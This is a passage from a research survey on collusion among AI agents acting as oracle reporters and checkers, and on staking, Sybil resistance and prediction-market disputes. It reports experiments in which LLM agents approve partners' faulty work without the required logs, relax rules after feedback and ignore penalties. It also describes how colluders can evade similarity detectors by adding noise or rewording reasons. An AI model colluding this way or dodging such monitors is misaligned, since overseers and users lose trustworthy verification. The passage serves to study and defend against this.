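The most effective remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono removed the message limit so that the agents could send complete logs, then planted faults in one agent's work. Without any punishment or memory wipe, the colluding agents read the logs and wrongly approved only 2 of 135 faulty pieces of work.

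This suggests that an operator should check whether honest agents can satisfy a rule before penalising those that break it. The remedy is less useful in a pricing market, where agents collude because it raises their profits.

### Training agents to insist on evidence

Luo and colleagues changed the agents instead of the game. They first showed why a fine for approving bad work is a poor way to train a checker. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and approving bad work costs an extra fine. Without evidence, an agent whose partner is right with probability *p* still does best by approving everything unless the fine exceeds

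(4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*).

| How often the partner is right | Fine needed |
|---|---|
| 87% | 11.4 points |
| 95% | 36 points |
| 99% | 196 points |

The fine has to be larger when the partner is better, because careless approval then rarely does harm. Stakes that are lost only after bad outcomes have the same weakness, so they would have to grow as AI agents become more reliable.

The solution of Luo and colleagues is to reward agents for how they reach a verdict. Their training method, PROVE, uses these scores:

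| What the agent received | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The complete log, and the partner's work is correct | +1 | −1 |
| The complete log, and the partner's work is wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Rejecting is now always better when the log is missing, however good the partner is. The agent can still earn more by obtaining the log and judging it correctly, so it doesn't learn to reject everything.

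The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes each, then tested it in ten-episode games with tasks it had not seen. The feedback agents received in the game stayed the same and still marked rejections of correct work as wrong.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accepted without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accepted without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
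| Own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The trained agents often still wrote that they had been wrong to reject, but after such feedback only 32% of their notes relaxed the rule, compared with 78% of the untrained agents' notes. When a note did relax the rule, the untrained agents acted on it in the next episode 72% of the time, and the trained agents 9% of the time.

Training also worked when the agent's partner was untrained. The trained agent accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts, while its partner still did so in 69%. Training remained effective when the rule was reworded and when the message limit was halved or doubled.

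The results were more mixed when agents could send the complete log. The trained model still accepted work without it in 33% of verdicts, down from 47.5% before training. Those figures use the study's strict check, which counts a log as missing if its formatting has changed. Under a more lenient check, the trained model's figure was 21%. The agents also became better at catching errors, rejecting 70% of faulty work, up from 25% before training.

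Luo and colleagues also rewarded each agent for solving its own task. In a version without this reward, the share of tasks solved fell from 86% to 81% after four rounds of training, and collusion fell less than it did with the reward. Training an agent to check more strictly can therefore make it worse at solving its own tasks, unless the training also maintains that skill.

PROVE has been tested on pairs of agents using one model and one rule. It requires a way to check that the evidence has arrived, and the agents must not control that check. A company could train its own agents with PROVE, but an open oracle network can't make outside operators do the same.

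### What a simulated deposit can show about real money

The models in these experiments owned nothing, and the deposit in *Breaking the Secret* was simulated, so its results show how models act when told they could lose 1,000. A real stake belongs to the operator, the person or company that runs the agent. The operator can change the prompt, switch models or leave the network. Real money might therefore deter an operator even if the model ignores the deposit. It might also fail to prevent collusion by a model that behaved perfectly in a simulation, because an operator who expects to profit can instruct the model to collude.

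The amounts can't be converted into dollars either. A deposit of 2,000 equalled the pay for 20 tasks in the simulation, but 20 tasks' pay might not be enough elsewhere. The required deposit rose with the temperature setting, which has no effect on what an agent earns or loses. Tran and Yu also found that rescaling the amounts of money alone can change what models do.

Simulated deposits, unlike real ones, cost nothing to hold, and agents in a simulation can't refuse to take part. An experiment that measures only collusion will therefore make the largest deposit look best.

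The biggest gap in these experiments is that none let colluders outvote whoever imposed the penalty. A manager or program always imposed it, whereas a coalition that wins UMA's vote escapes slashing. The experiments therefore didn't test stakes in the situation where they matter most for an oracle.

Simulations are still a cheap way to find faults in a scheme. Researchers could let the manager make mistakes and see whether agents start filing false reports once they can expect to gain from it. They could also check whether a model responds to a penalty at all. Most of Cahyono's DeepSeek and Gemini pairs carried on after a message told them exactly what they were losing points for. An operator that staked real money on such agents would have to intervene itself to avoid losing that money.

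## Proposed designs for verifying agents, diversity and stakes

In those experiments, the penalties always reached the intended agents. But in an open network, one operator can run ten agents under ten names, or replace a punished agent with a copy. Researchers have proposed many designs for this setting but support most of them with arguments and calculations, not experiments.

### Methods borrowed from human cartel cases

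Idowu and colleagues reviewed how authorities fight cartels among firms and asked what each method would need to work in a network of AI agents. They call the work conceptual and did not test the methods.

Fines and bans are the most familiar way to deter collusion. A network can cut an agent's reward, remove its access to tools or message channels, or exclude it temporarily or permanently. In simulations by Chica and colleagues (2024), which the survey cites, raising the penalty for charging more than the market average brought collusion between Q-learning programs close to zero. But sanctions require the network to identify the responsible agent and keep track of it. Idowu and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear which agent, or which part of its training, produced a collusive result. A developer can also change 1% of a banned model's parameters and deploy it as a new agent.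 Nobody has settled how much an agent must change before it counts as a different one.

Leniency programmes give immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion this way. For this to work with AI agents, the one that confessed would have to hand over logs that somebody can check, and the others would have to face a penalty large enough to make confessing worthwhile. Banerjee (2023) designed a version for pricing programs that guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but only if the others retaliate. In theory, every seller then rushes to cut first and the guarantee never has to pay out. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents could file false reports, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect rewards. An agent that has only learned to keep its price high may also be unable to recognise this as collusion,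 and so could not confess to it.

Monitoring requires random audits and records of what agents send, do and store in memory. The main difficulty is that agents with the same training may act alike without coordinating, so an auditor who punishes every suspicious pattern will also punish some agents that did not collude. Agents that do collude may also learn to add noise that hides their agreement. In an oracle with many independent operators, the operators would first have to agree to share their logs.

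Market design is meant to prevent collusion from starting. A network can collect sealed answers, delay publishing results, or give agents new pseudonyms every round. Agents may still signal through the timing of their actions, and these restrictions also hinder honest cooperation. Some of the measures interfere with each other. For example, changing pseudonyms prevents two agents from forming a lasting partnership, but it also lets a banned agent return under a new pseudonym unless someone keeps a private record of which pseudonyms belong to which agent.

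For governance, Idowu and colleagues suggest that operators should document each agent's model and instructions, that the team tuning the agents should have no control over the thresholds for detecting collusion, and that people should be able to shut the system down. They admit that people cannot review millions of interactions a day, and that agents may learn to manipulate automated overseers. It is also unclear whether the model's developer, the firm that adapted it or the platform should be liable.

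### Mixing and rotating agents

Idowu and colleagues recommend using models from several providers, because copies of one model are more likely to settle on the same focal point. They cite experiments by Keppo and colleagues, but these mostly tested differences other than provider. Lee found no general benefit from mixing providers.

Other designs mix providers for different reasons. *Decentralized Intent-Based Multi-Robot Task Planner with LLM Oracles on Hyperledger Fabric* (Keramat, Salimi and Westerlund, 2026) combines plans from several vendors' models so that a dominant provider cannot steer robots towards its own interests. Ruan and Zhang use several providers to limit the damage if an attacker compromises one model. Mixing providers seems better suited to these more modest aims than to preventing collusion.

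Rotation changes which agents work together, or replaces their model versions, before a partnership can become stable. It is less reliable if newcomers can learn to collude from their partners, as most did in Cahyono's tests.

Rotation protects well against agents that need time to find each other, but not against agents that already have the same owner, because each new panel gives the owner another chance at a majority. Suppose an oracle draws seven reporters at random from a large pool for each question, and one party secretly runs 30% of the pool. That party will hold a majority on about 13% of panels. Over 20 questions, it has a 93% chance of controlling at least one panel, and it can answer honestly until then.

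Ruan and Zhang also rotate the people who judge disputes. None of them may be the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same type in a row. Each of the seven adjudicators deposits a seventh of the project's value, and a decision to punish one of them needs five votes. Buying five adjudicators would therefore cost at least 71% of the project's value, which Ruan and Zhang call economically irrational. But an attacker who could steal the whole value would still make a profit of up to 29% of it.

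### Reducing the votes of participants that behave alike

A network could also give less weight to participants that behave alike, without changing its membership. In *Coordination Collapse and the Optimality of Silence*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, Yusuf (2026) proposes this for the validators that maintain Ethereum's ledger and expects it to apply to oracles too.

Each participant has a behaviour record, M, which is a list of numbers describing its recent actions, such as how early or late it votes. The formula compares this record with the average record of all participants:

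d = 1 − correlation(M, average M)

A participant's share of the vote is then

stake × d / sum of (stake × d) over all participants.

Yusuf argues that a cartel whose members behave identically will lose almost all of its votes, however much it has staked.

This weighting can let a minority of colluders decide the answer. In a small example, seven reporters have equal stakes, and their records show only whether they answered early (1) or late (−1) on four previous questions. Four honest reporters use the same software and have the record 1, 1, −1, −1. Three colluders share an operator and have the record 1, −1, 1, −1. The average record is 1, 0.14, −0.14, −1. Its correlation is 0.8 with the honest record and 0.6 with the colluders' record, so *d* is 0.2 for each honest reporter and 0.4 for each colluder. The honest total is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 and the colluders' total is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The colluders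 hold three of the seven stakes but have 60% of the votes, which is enough to decide the answer.

This happens because the formula compares each participant with the average rather than with its fellow colluders. Yusuf's proof assumes that the cartel's correlation with the average approaches 1, which is true only if the cartel dominates the average.

*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) compares agents with one another instead. One of its rules divides an agent's vote by the number of agents, including itself, that usually give the same answers, so a group that usually agrees counts as about one vote, whatever its size. The table applies the same idea to behaviour records, assuming that reporters who differ have uncorrelated records.

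| The seven reporters | Colluders' share of stakes | Their votes under Yusuf's formula | Their votes if each group counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four identical colluders, three honest reporters who all differ | 57% | 12% | 25% |
| Three identical colluders, four identical honest reporters | 43% | 60% | 50% |
| One liar, six identical honest reporters | 14% | 91% | 50% |
| Four colluders who all differ, three honest reporters who all differ | 57% | 57% | 57% |
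| Four colluders who all differ, three identical honest reporters | 57% | 85% | 80% |

Both rules work well in the first row, the case they are meant for. In the next two rows, they penalise honest reporters for being alike. Yusuf calls this the most serious objection and suggests first subtracting whatever behaviour honest participants have in common. But this requires a way to identify the honest participants. If most participants are colluding, the network will subtract the cartel's common behaviour instead.

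The last two rows show how colluders can avoid the penalty. Software can easily add random delays or reword its reasons. Yusuf acknowledges that an attacker could split into 1,000 slightly different participants and coordinate just once. To counter this, Yusuf proposes measuring behaviour over 28 days, but has no proof that this works. Colluders who acted independently for 27 days and together on the last would leave a trace in only one day of the record, and coordinating on that day could be enough to settle a very large bet.

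Yusuf's simulations don't resolve this. Yusuf reports that attacks by identical colluders always succeed under ordinary voting and never under the new formula. But attacks by uncorrelated participants fail under both rules, so the simulations don't seem to include colluders who look independent and then vote together.

Separately, the figures for Ethereum don't match the published values of *d*. Yusuf reports that the three largest validator groups hold 57.2% of the stake but get 15.7% of the votes under the formula, while small independent validators get 60.2%. If the figure for independent validators is right, the published values give the three groups about 32%, just below the one-third share that could disrupt the system.

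### Telling copies from independent agreement

A rule that counted only shared mistakes would not penalise honest reporters for agreeing on the truth. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* includes such a rule but notes that it is circular, because the consensus decides which answers are mistakes. If five of seven reporters lie, the two honest ones will appear to share an error. An oracle could instead count shared mistakes on old questions whose answers are now settled, but colluders can answer those honestly.

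Even a perfect comparison of answers would not be enough. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, considers two reporters who are each right 70% of the time and both answer "yes". If the second copied the first, the chance that "yes" is right is still 70%. If they worked independently, it is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5%.

The two answers look the same in both cases, so no rule based only on the answers can be correct in both. The best compromise is about seven percentage points off in each.

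Bara also tested a program that groups reports by how similar their written reasons are. Changing how the reports were presented altered the average number of groups by 1.4, while quadrupling the number of independent sources altered it by only 0.04. Colluders could therefore get past such a filter by rewording their reasons, and honest reporters who had checked different sources might still be grouped together.

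Other proposals use votes or rankings, which colluders can also adjust. In *Fortytwo* (2025), nodes rank one another's answers. If one node ranks another in the top half too often, the system gives less weight to its support for that node. With seven nodes, the typical threshold is 70% of rounds. A node that always supports another can have the weight of that support cut by 95%, but a node that does so in 70% of rounds faces no cut. Two honest nodes that always give good answers, and so rank each other highly, could also have their support for each other cut by 95%.

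*Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026) calculates that a penalty for coordination would reduce the influence of five fake agents among ten honest ones from 33% to 17%. This assumes that the system detects their coordination perfectly. If it detects none, their influence is 34% under the same formula.

Rules that stop near-copies from gaining influence also have mathematical limits. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) proves that, under every rule in a broad class of these, adding one participant gives another more weight in some cases. An attacker might therefore add a decoy account to strengthen a different one.

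Ruan and Zhang use similarity more cautiously. Their system compares how agents rank all the options in a vote and flags pairs whose rankings are unusually close. If a flagged group could decide the result, the system delays the proposal so that people can investigate. A mistaken flag can therefore delay a decision, but it doesn't take votes from honest agents. They admit that a coalition can stay below the flagging threshold.

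### What a network has to verify

A stake deters an agent only if the money exists and the network can take it. Verifying operator diversity requires proof that two agents have different owners, and verifying model diversity requires proof that each agent runs the model it claims to. The available tools verify different conditions.

| Tool | What it can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
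| Deposit in a smart contract | The money is there, and the contract can take it under fixed rules | Who owns it, and whether a report was false |
| Identity registry | A certain account controls the agent | Whether another account has the same owner |
| Hardware attestation | A certain program ran on protected hardware | Whether its sources were true, and who owns the agent |
| Repeated computation | Running the model again gives the same result | Whether the model was right, and who owns the agent |
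| Cryptographic proof of a model's output | A certain model produced the output from a certain input | Whether the input was true, and who owns the agent |

Deposits are the easiest to check, because anyone can read the contract. The withdrawal period matters as well as the amount. If a reporter can withdraw its deposit after two days but a dispute can take four, it can cheat and withdraw the deposit before being penalised.

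Hardware attestation uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot normally tamper with. The environment signs a statement identifying the program it ran. This works best when the whole model runs inside the protected hardware. If the program only forwards questions to a company's model over the internet, the statement identifies that program but not the model.

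Rerunning a computation is an unreliable way to check an agent whose outputs vary randomly. In the trial by Wen and colleagues, GPT-4o often changed its answer between runs, so a checker who reran it once could easily accuse an honest reporter. Ruan and Zhang require an exact match only for tasks that always have the same output. For valuable tasks whose output can vary, they compare the work of several agents, and people decide contested cases.

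Proof of the model still wouldn't prove that its errors are independent of other models' errors, as Kota's panel showed.

No tool in the table can show that two agents have different owners. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes the private key to a blockchain account as a bearer asset, because whoever holds this secret code controls the account. One person can hold a thousand keys. Ruan and Zhang therefore record an ownership chain that traces every agent back to the human responsible for it, and any agent that another agent creates has the same owner as its creator. Penalties then apply to the person even if the agent changes. But a registrar has to check people's identities when they join, and a determined attacker could register through friends or shell companies.

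### What an ERC-8004 registration proves

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a common standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It has three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file describing its services.
- The reputation registry stores ratings from clients.
- The validation registry records checks by others, who might repeat the agent's work, use protected hardware or supply a cryptographic proof.

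The standard provides places to store these claims but does little to verify them. De Rossi and colleagues left users to check whether an agent controls the web domain it lists, because doing so on the blockchain would have required an oracle network. A later version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, warns that fake accounts can still inflate ratings and that registration doesn't guarantee an agent can do what it advertises. It also leaves stakes and slashing to other protocols.

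In the online discussion of *ERC-8004*, one developer noted that the language model is not part of an agent's signature. An operator can therefore change the model while keeping the same identity and ratings. The identity is also a transferable token, so a cheat can buy an agent with a good record.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 173,473 agent registrations on three blockchains up to May 2026. Only 3% to 15% of the agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file that listed a service. On Ethereum, 1% of accounts held 58.5% of the agents. Some of that concentration comes from platforms that register agents for their customers, so agents held by one account may have different operators. Nobody had yet deployed the validation registry on these blockchains.

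The ratings were even less reliable. Xiong and colleagues traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer, and flagged groups of reviewers whose funding led back to the same source. These groups included 59% to 91% of reviewers. A shared source of funds suggests a common owner but doesn't prove it, and a careful attacker could avoid being flagged by funding each account separately. A single false rating was enough to raise the typical agent's average above 90 out of 100, at a cost of about 5.5 cents on Ethereum.

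### Why a stake for each agent doesn't stop a wealthy party

In another comment on *ERC-8004*, a participant proposed making identities more expensive by requiring a stake for every agent, so that creating 10,000 fake agents would take 10,000 times the capital of creating one.

A deposit stops someone from creating fake agents for almost nothing. But if 100 honest operators each run one agent, an attacker can still get a majority by running 101. The table assumes that half of the honest operators leave when the deposit rises to $10,000, and that capital costs 10% a year.

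| Deposit per agent | Honest agents | Agents the attacker needs | Money the attacker must lock up | Cost of locking it up for a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100 | 101 | $1,010 | $2 |
| $1,000 | 100 | 101 | $101,000 | $194 |
| $10,000 | 50 | 51 | $510,000 | $981 |

Raising the deposit from $1,000 to $10,000 makes the attack only about five times as expensive, because it also drives out honest participants. If the winning majority keeps its deposits, as in UMA's vote, the attacker loses only the amount in the last column plus any fall in the deposit's value. If an independent judge can slash all the false reporters, the attacker risks the whole amount in the second-to-last column.

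Weighting votes by stake doesn't limit a wealthy party's influence. Quadratic voting tries to do so by charging *n*² tokens for *n* votes. A voter with 10,000 tokens can buy 100 votes through one account, but splitting the tokens equally among 100 accounts buys ten votes per account, or 1,000 in total. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that this weakness becomes acute when AI agents can create accounts cheaply. A rule that limits the power of large stakes therefore depends on knowing who owns each account.

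Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting influence per owner instead of per account, using verified identities or shared sources of funds to identify owners. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) does not need to identify owners because it limits how much trust can flow to an unknown group. Each agent states how much money it is willing to risk on each agent it trusts, and a payment must follow a chain of these links with enough unused trust. If honest agents have only two links to an attacker's accounts, each worth $10, they can have at most $20 at risk at a time. Creating 10,000 more accounts that trust one another would not raise that limit.

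*AgentValve* limits payments. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier system, SumUp, that applied a similar idea to votes. An oracle could use SumUp to limit the votes of a large group with few links to trusted reporters. The oracle would have to choose the first trusted reporters itself, and an attacker could still gain influence by slowly earning trust under many names.

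## The record of oracles and pricing software in use

UMA doesn't require voters to prove that their accounts have different owners. But its votes and the bets on Polymarket are both public, so journalists and researchers have been able to compare them. The voters seem to be mostly people. Bloomberg's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes them as anonymous crypto traders who argue about outcomes in an online chatroom. Some accounts may belong to bots, which UMA allows, but the ledger doesn't show which ones.

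### The Ukraine minerals vote

In March 2025, Polymarket users traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree by the end of the month to a deal giving the United States access to its rare earths. On March 24 and 25, the price of "yes" rose from 9% to 100%, according to Malwa (2025). The two countries were still negotiating and had signed nothing.

Proposing "yes" required a bond of only $750. Someone challenged the proposal, which sent the question to a vote of UMA's token holders. According to Schuh, one holder with about 25% of the votes backed "yes". "Yes" won, so the contract paid out even though the deal did not yet exist.

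Polymarket admitted that the market had resolved too soon and "against the expectations of our users", as quoted in Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. But it said this was not a market failure, refused refunds and promised clearer rules. UMA's supporters denied that anyone had attacked the oracle and said it had worked as intended.

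A trader who bought "yes" at 9 cents received a dollar per share, so $10,000 would have become about $111,000 if enough shares had been for sale at that price. Yet CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* reported that nobody seemed to have made much money. It identified the attacker as the account BornTooLate.eth, which had accumulated more than 1.3 million UMA tokens. Those tokens would make up 25% of the vote only if about 5.2 million were voted in total, so the 25% figure may include other accounts.

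A holder with 25% could not have won alone. Under UMA's current rule, which requires 65% of staked tokens, other voters would have had to supply at least another 40%. They may have worked with the large holder, misjudged the evidence, or voted "yes" because they expected it to win and wanted to avoid the penalty for losing. The votes look the same in each case. It is well established that the result was false, but not that anyone organised an attack.

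### Who votes and what they have bet

Three news organisations published separate analyses of UMA's voters in spring 2026. Bloomberg found that nine wallets had cast about half of all votes on Polymarket disputes over three years, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*. Gensyn credits this finding to the *Wall Street Journal*, but the Journal published a different investigation, *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026). That investigation linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, according to *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026). Market Briefs reports more than 300 disputes in which a voter had an open bet. Barron's (2026) ran a smaller check.

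| Who counted | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Votes over three years | Nine wallets cast about half |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Disputes over the past year | The ten largest wallets held over half of the votes in most disputes |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Disputes over the past year | In about one in five, at least one voter had a bet on the result |
| Barron's | Random sample of 50 votes over four months | In 36, at least one voter had a bet on the result |

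The last two results are too far apart for chance to explain. With a sample of 50, Barron's figure of 72% could easily be off by 12 percentage points, but not by 50. The two newspapers covered different periods and may have linked wallets to bettors in different ways. Both could also have missed voters who bet through an unconnected wallet.

One person may own several of the nine wallets, which would make control more concentrated than it looks, or a wallet may hold tokens for many people.

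In all 36 of Barron's cases, the voters with bets voted for the side they had bet on. A corrupt voter would do this, but so would an honest one who studied the question and then bet and voted according to their conclusion. A better test would take questions on which independent experts agree and compare the votes of people with and without bets. If the bettors were wrong more often, and their errors always favoured their own bets, honest belief would be a poor explanation.

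One UMA voter, known as Scout, openly defended voting on markets in which he had bets. He told the Journal that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". The group UMA.rocks had removed him over allegations of market manipulation. He has a point, since people who follow an obscure question closely are often those who bet on it, but a well-informed voter can still vote for the answer that wins his bet.

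An older analysis by DL News found that the wallets of prominent members of a trading chat group had won thousands of dollars on disputed markets and rarely lost money on them. One member, who was among the top ten winners in seven such markets, denied wrongdoing and said the group often disagreed about outcomes. Skilled traders would also win often, so a record of winning doesn't prove collusion.

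Large voters can also profit without changing a result. Barron's found that the price in a market about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping seemed to move because a voter with roughly 10% of the votes announced a "yes" vote on Discord. A voter who expects this reaction could buy shares first, announce the vote and then sell. UMA's secret ballot does not prevent such announcements.

### The Iran peace-deal vote

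The largest of these disputes began in June 2026, over contracts on whether the United States and Iran would sign a permanent peace deal by various dates. Traders had traded more than $345 million in them when the dispute started, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). The total later reached $479 million, including $177 million in the contract with the June 15 deadline.

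The two governments announced an agreement on the weekend before that deadline. Traders then disagreed about two points:

- **Was the deal permanent?** The memorandum declared an "immediate and permanent end of military operations". But it also committed both sides to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days, and the contract excluded deals that were explicitly temporary.
- **Was it in time?** Trump signed the document on June 17. The contract also accepted public confirmation by both governments, so "yes" voters pointed to Trump's statement that the deal was "now complete" and to confirmation from Iran's Supreme National Security Council. Losing bettors replied that the United States had never officially confirmed a signing.

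UMA's voters chose "yes", and Polymarket paid out accordingly. Some losing bettors threatened to sue. One of them, Omer Aganihu, analysed the vote. In Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling*, he says that 565 voters took part, the seven largest held 50.3% of the votes, and all seven voted "yes". He also linked at least three wallets that voted "yes" with bets on "yes".

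While voting was still open, The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reported that more than 99% of voting power had backed "yes". If that share held, about 98% of the votes outside the seven largest wallets were also for "yes". The seven therefore did not override the other voters, though some of the others may have followed their lead. The vote count doesn't support Ynetnews's conclusion that seven people effectively decided the result.

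The five largest holders could together have blocked a result and forced another round of voting by refusing to support an answer. They held 41.7% of the votes, which left everyone else with at most 58.3%, short of the 65% needed.

### Manipulation, conflict of interest or unclear wording

Unclear wording seems to be the main cause of the Iran dispute. A careful reader with no money at stake could have reached either answer on permanence. Aganihu's evidence also suggests a conflict of interest, but three wallets with bets cannot explain 99% support.

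A better oracle also could not have settled what "suit" meant in a $240 million market on whether Ukraine's president would wear one before July 2025. According to Gensyn, the oracle first accepted "yes" after news outlets published pictures of him in formal clothes. Token holders then changed the answer to "no", arguing that a similar outfit had not counted as a suit before.

Another dispute, in June 2026, was over whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31. Traders who bet on "yes" argued that it had sold some before the deadline, although it disclosed this only afterwards. Voters had to decide whether a sale counted if the public could not have known about it by then. "No" won with 98.6% of voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

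The votes were strikingly close to unanimous, given how hard traders found it to agree on these questions. A voter who thinks "no" is slightly more likely to be right may still vote "yes" after seeing in the public discussion that the large holders prefer it, because the losing side is penalised. Real consensus would produce the same count as this kind of conformity, so a lopsided vote is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

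In Nechepurenko's records, the creators of 185,550 questions published 1,549 clarifications of the rules on the ledger. Of the clarifications that could be matched to a request for an answer, 83% appeared after the request was created but before anyone had proposed an answer. Polymarket's system normally creates the request when it sets up the question, so people may have placed bets before they saw the clarification. The records give exact times for proposals and disputes, but not for when there was enough evidence to answer a question, so they can't show how many proposals came too early.

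Disputes are also becoming more common. UMA's voters ruled on 230 contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier. The April contracts had attracted more than $1 billion in trading. Polymarket told the Journal that only 0.2% of its contracts trigger a dispute, according to Webull, but that percentage gives a contract with $177 million of trading the same weight as one with $500.

The Ukraine case differs from the others because Polymarket itself said no deal had been confirmed. It is the strongest candidate for manipulation among them, though nobody has identified a large profit.

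### What slashing did

Slashing probably did little to discourage false votes in any of these cases. In the Ukraine vote, it took tokens from people who had refused to confirm a deal that didn't exist, and gave those tokens to the winning side. Even if BornTooLate.eth had voted all 1.3 million of its tokens and lost, a 0.1% penalty would have taken only 1,300 of them.

In the Iran vote, less than 1% of the votes were on the losing side. For every million tokens voted, the losing voters lost fewer than ten in total. The reward for joining the majority was therefore tiny, apart from any tokens taken from holders who didn't vote.

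At a dollar a token, these penalties would be small next to the bets. Aganihu alone lost about $2,300 on his bet. A small voter can rarely change the result, so a bet gives it little reason to vote dishonestly. The largest wallet in the Iran vote had 16.7% of the votes, so a bet could give it a strong reason to do so.

UMA's main deterrent is the expected fall in its token's price after a corrupt result. Yet Polymarket was still sending disputes to UMA more than a year after the Ukraine vote. Large token holders may conclude that they can survive one bad result, particularly in a small market. They might still fear the reaction to an obviously false answer in a market worth hundreds of millions.

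### When the reporters are honest but the source is not

Some traders have influenced an oracle's answer without involving its reporters. Polymarket offers contracts on whether bitcoin will rise or fall over five minutes, and settles them with a Chainlink price feed instead of a vote. Researchers at Stanford University and Singapore Management University examined about 16,000 of these contracts over two months. They found repeated bursts of buying or selling on the exchange Binance in the last seconds before settlement, according to CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026).

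A trader with a large bet on "up" can buy enough bitcoin to push the price above the level at which the bet pays, collect the winnings and then sell the bitcoin. The researchers estimate that this strategy moved about $1.28 million from ordinary users to more sophisticated traders, an average of $80 per contract. People probably chose the strategy, but software seems to have carried it out, because the trades were timed to the second.

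Chainlink's nodes could report the price perfectly in every one of these cases, so slashing them would not punish anyone responsible, and a more varied set of nodes would not correct the price. Settling the contract on an average price would help more. If a trader raises the price by $60 for the last five seconds, a contract that settles on the final price settles $60 higher, but one that settles on the average over the last minute settles only $5 higher.

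Gensyn lists other attacks on an oracle's sources. In October 2022, an attacker drove up the price of a thinly traded token called MANGO, borrowed against the inflated tokens and took about $114 million. One trader won more than $21,000 on readings from the Paris temperature sensor, and the authorities are investigating whether somebody heated it, perhaps with a hairdryer. These attacks required no collusion among reporters. If an oracle prevents collusion, attackers may target its sources instead.

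### Pricing software at German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence on pricing algorithms in a real market. It examines petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations there must report every price change to a public office, which gave the researchers detailed prices for the whole country.

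The data didn't show which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden, lasting shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to rivals. A station with several of these shifts at about the same time probably had new software.

They then compared profit margins before and after adoption:

| Local market | What happened to margins |
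|---|---|
| One station, which adopted | No clear change |
| Two stations, one of which adopted | No clear change |
| Two stations, both of which adopted | Margins rose |

A 2020 version of the study put the rise in the last row at 28%. Margins began to increase only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software, which would be consistent with the programs slowly learning not to undercut each other.

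If the software raised margins just by predicting demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without local competitors. They barely changed there, as the first row shows, so the effect seems to come from weaker competition.

However, stations did not adopt at random. A manager might buy pricing software because local profits are about to rise. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from adoption by other stations of the same brand. A brand's headquarters often makes such decisions for many stations at once, for reasons unrelated to conditions in one town. The method could still mislead if headquarters introduced another change along with the software that raised margins only where stations had competitors.

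In this market, people chose whether to install the software, which then set or recommended prices. The software was not a language model. The data don't show how any of the programs worked, or whether two neighbouring stations used the same one. If both stations bought their software from the same supplier, the supplier might have coordinated their prices, which would be a different problem from two programs learning to collude.

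The study offers some support for mixing kinds of decision-maker. Prices did not rise in markets with one algorithm and one conventional seller, and the Q-learning program and the language model similarly failed to settle into collusion in the experiments of Keppo and colleagues. But the study did not compare two copies of one program with two different programs, so it does not show whether requiring neighbouring stations to use software from different suppliers would lower prices. The conventional station may also have prevented the increase only because it reacted slowly to its rival. If so, a fast algorithm from another supplier would not have the same effect.

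### Stakes and copied scores on Bittensor

Bittensor is a blockchain network in which AI services earn a token called TAO. It has many subnets, each devoted to a task such as generating text or making forecasts. In a subnet, participants called miners provide the service, and validators score their work. The network combines the scores, giving more weight to validators with more stake. Validators generally earn more when their scores are close to the combined result.

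On Bittensor, people or companies own the stakes and choose the software, but programs do most of the scoring. This makes it closer than UMA to a network of AI reporters, although its validators are not necessarily autonomous agents.

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined records from all 64 subnets active on the Bittensor network at the time. Both stakes and rewards were highly concentrated, and rewards depended far more on how much a participant had staked than on the quality of its work. Staking can thus become a way for wealthy participants to earn more rather than a deposit that keeps them careful.

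Lui and Sun propose capping the influence of the largest stakes at the 88th percentile. In their data, this would increase the number of wallets needed to control a majority. But as with quadratic voting, a large holder could evade the cap by splitting its stake among several wallets.

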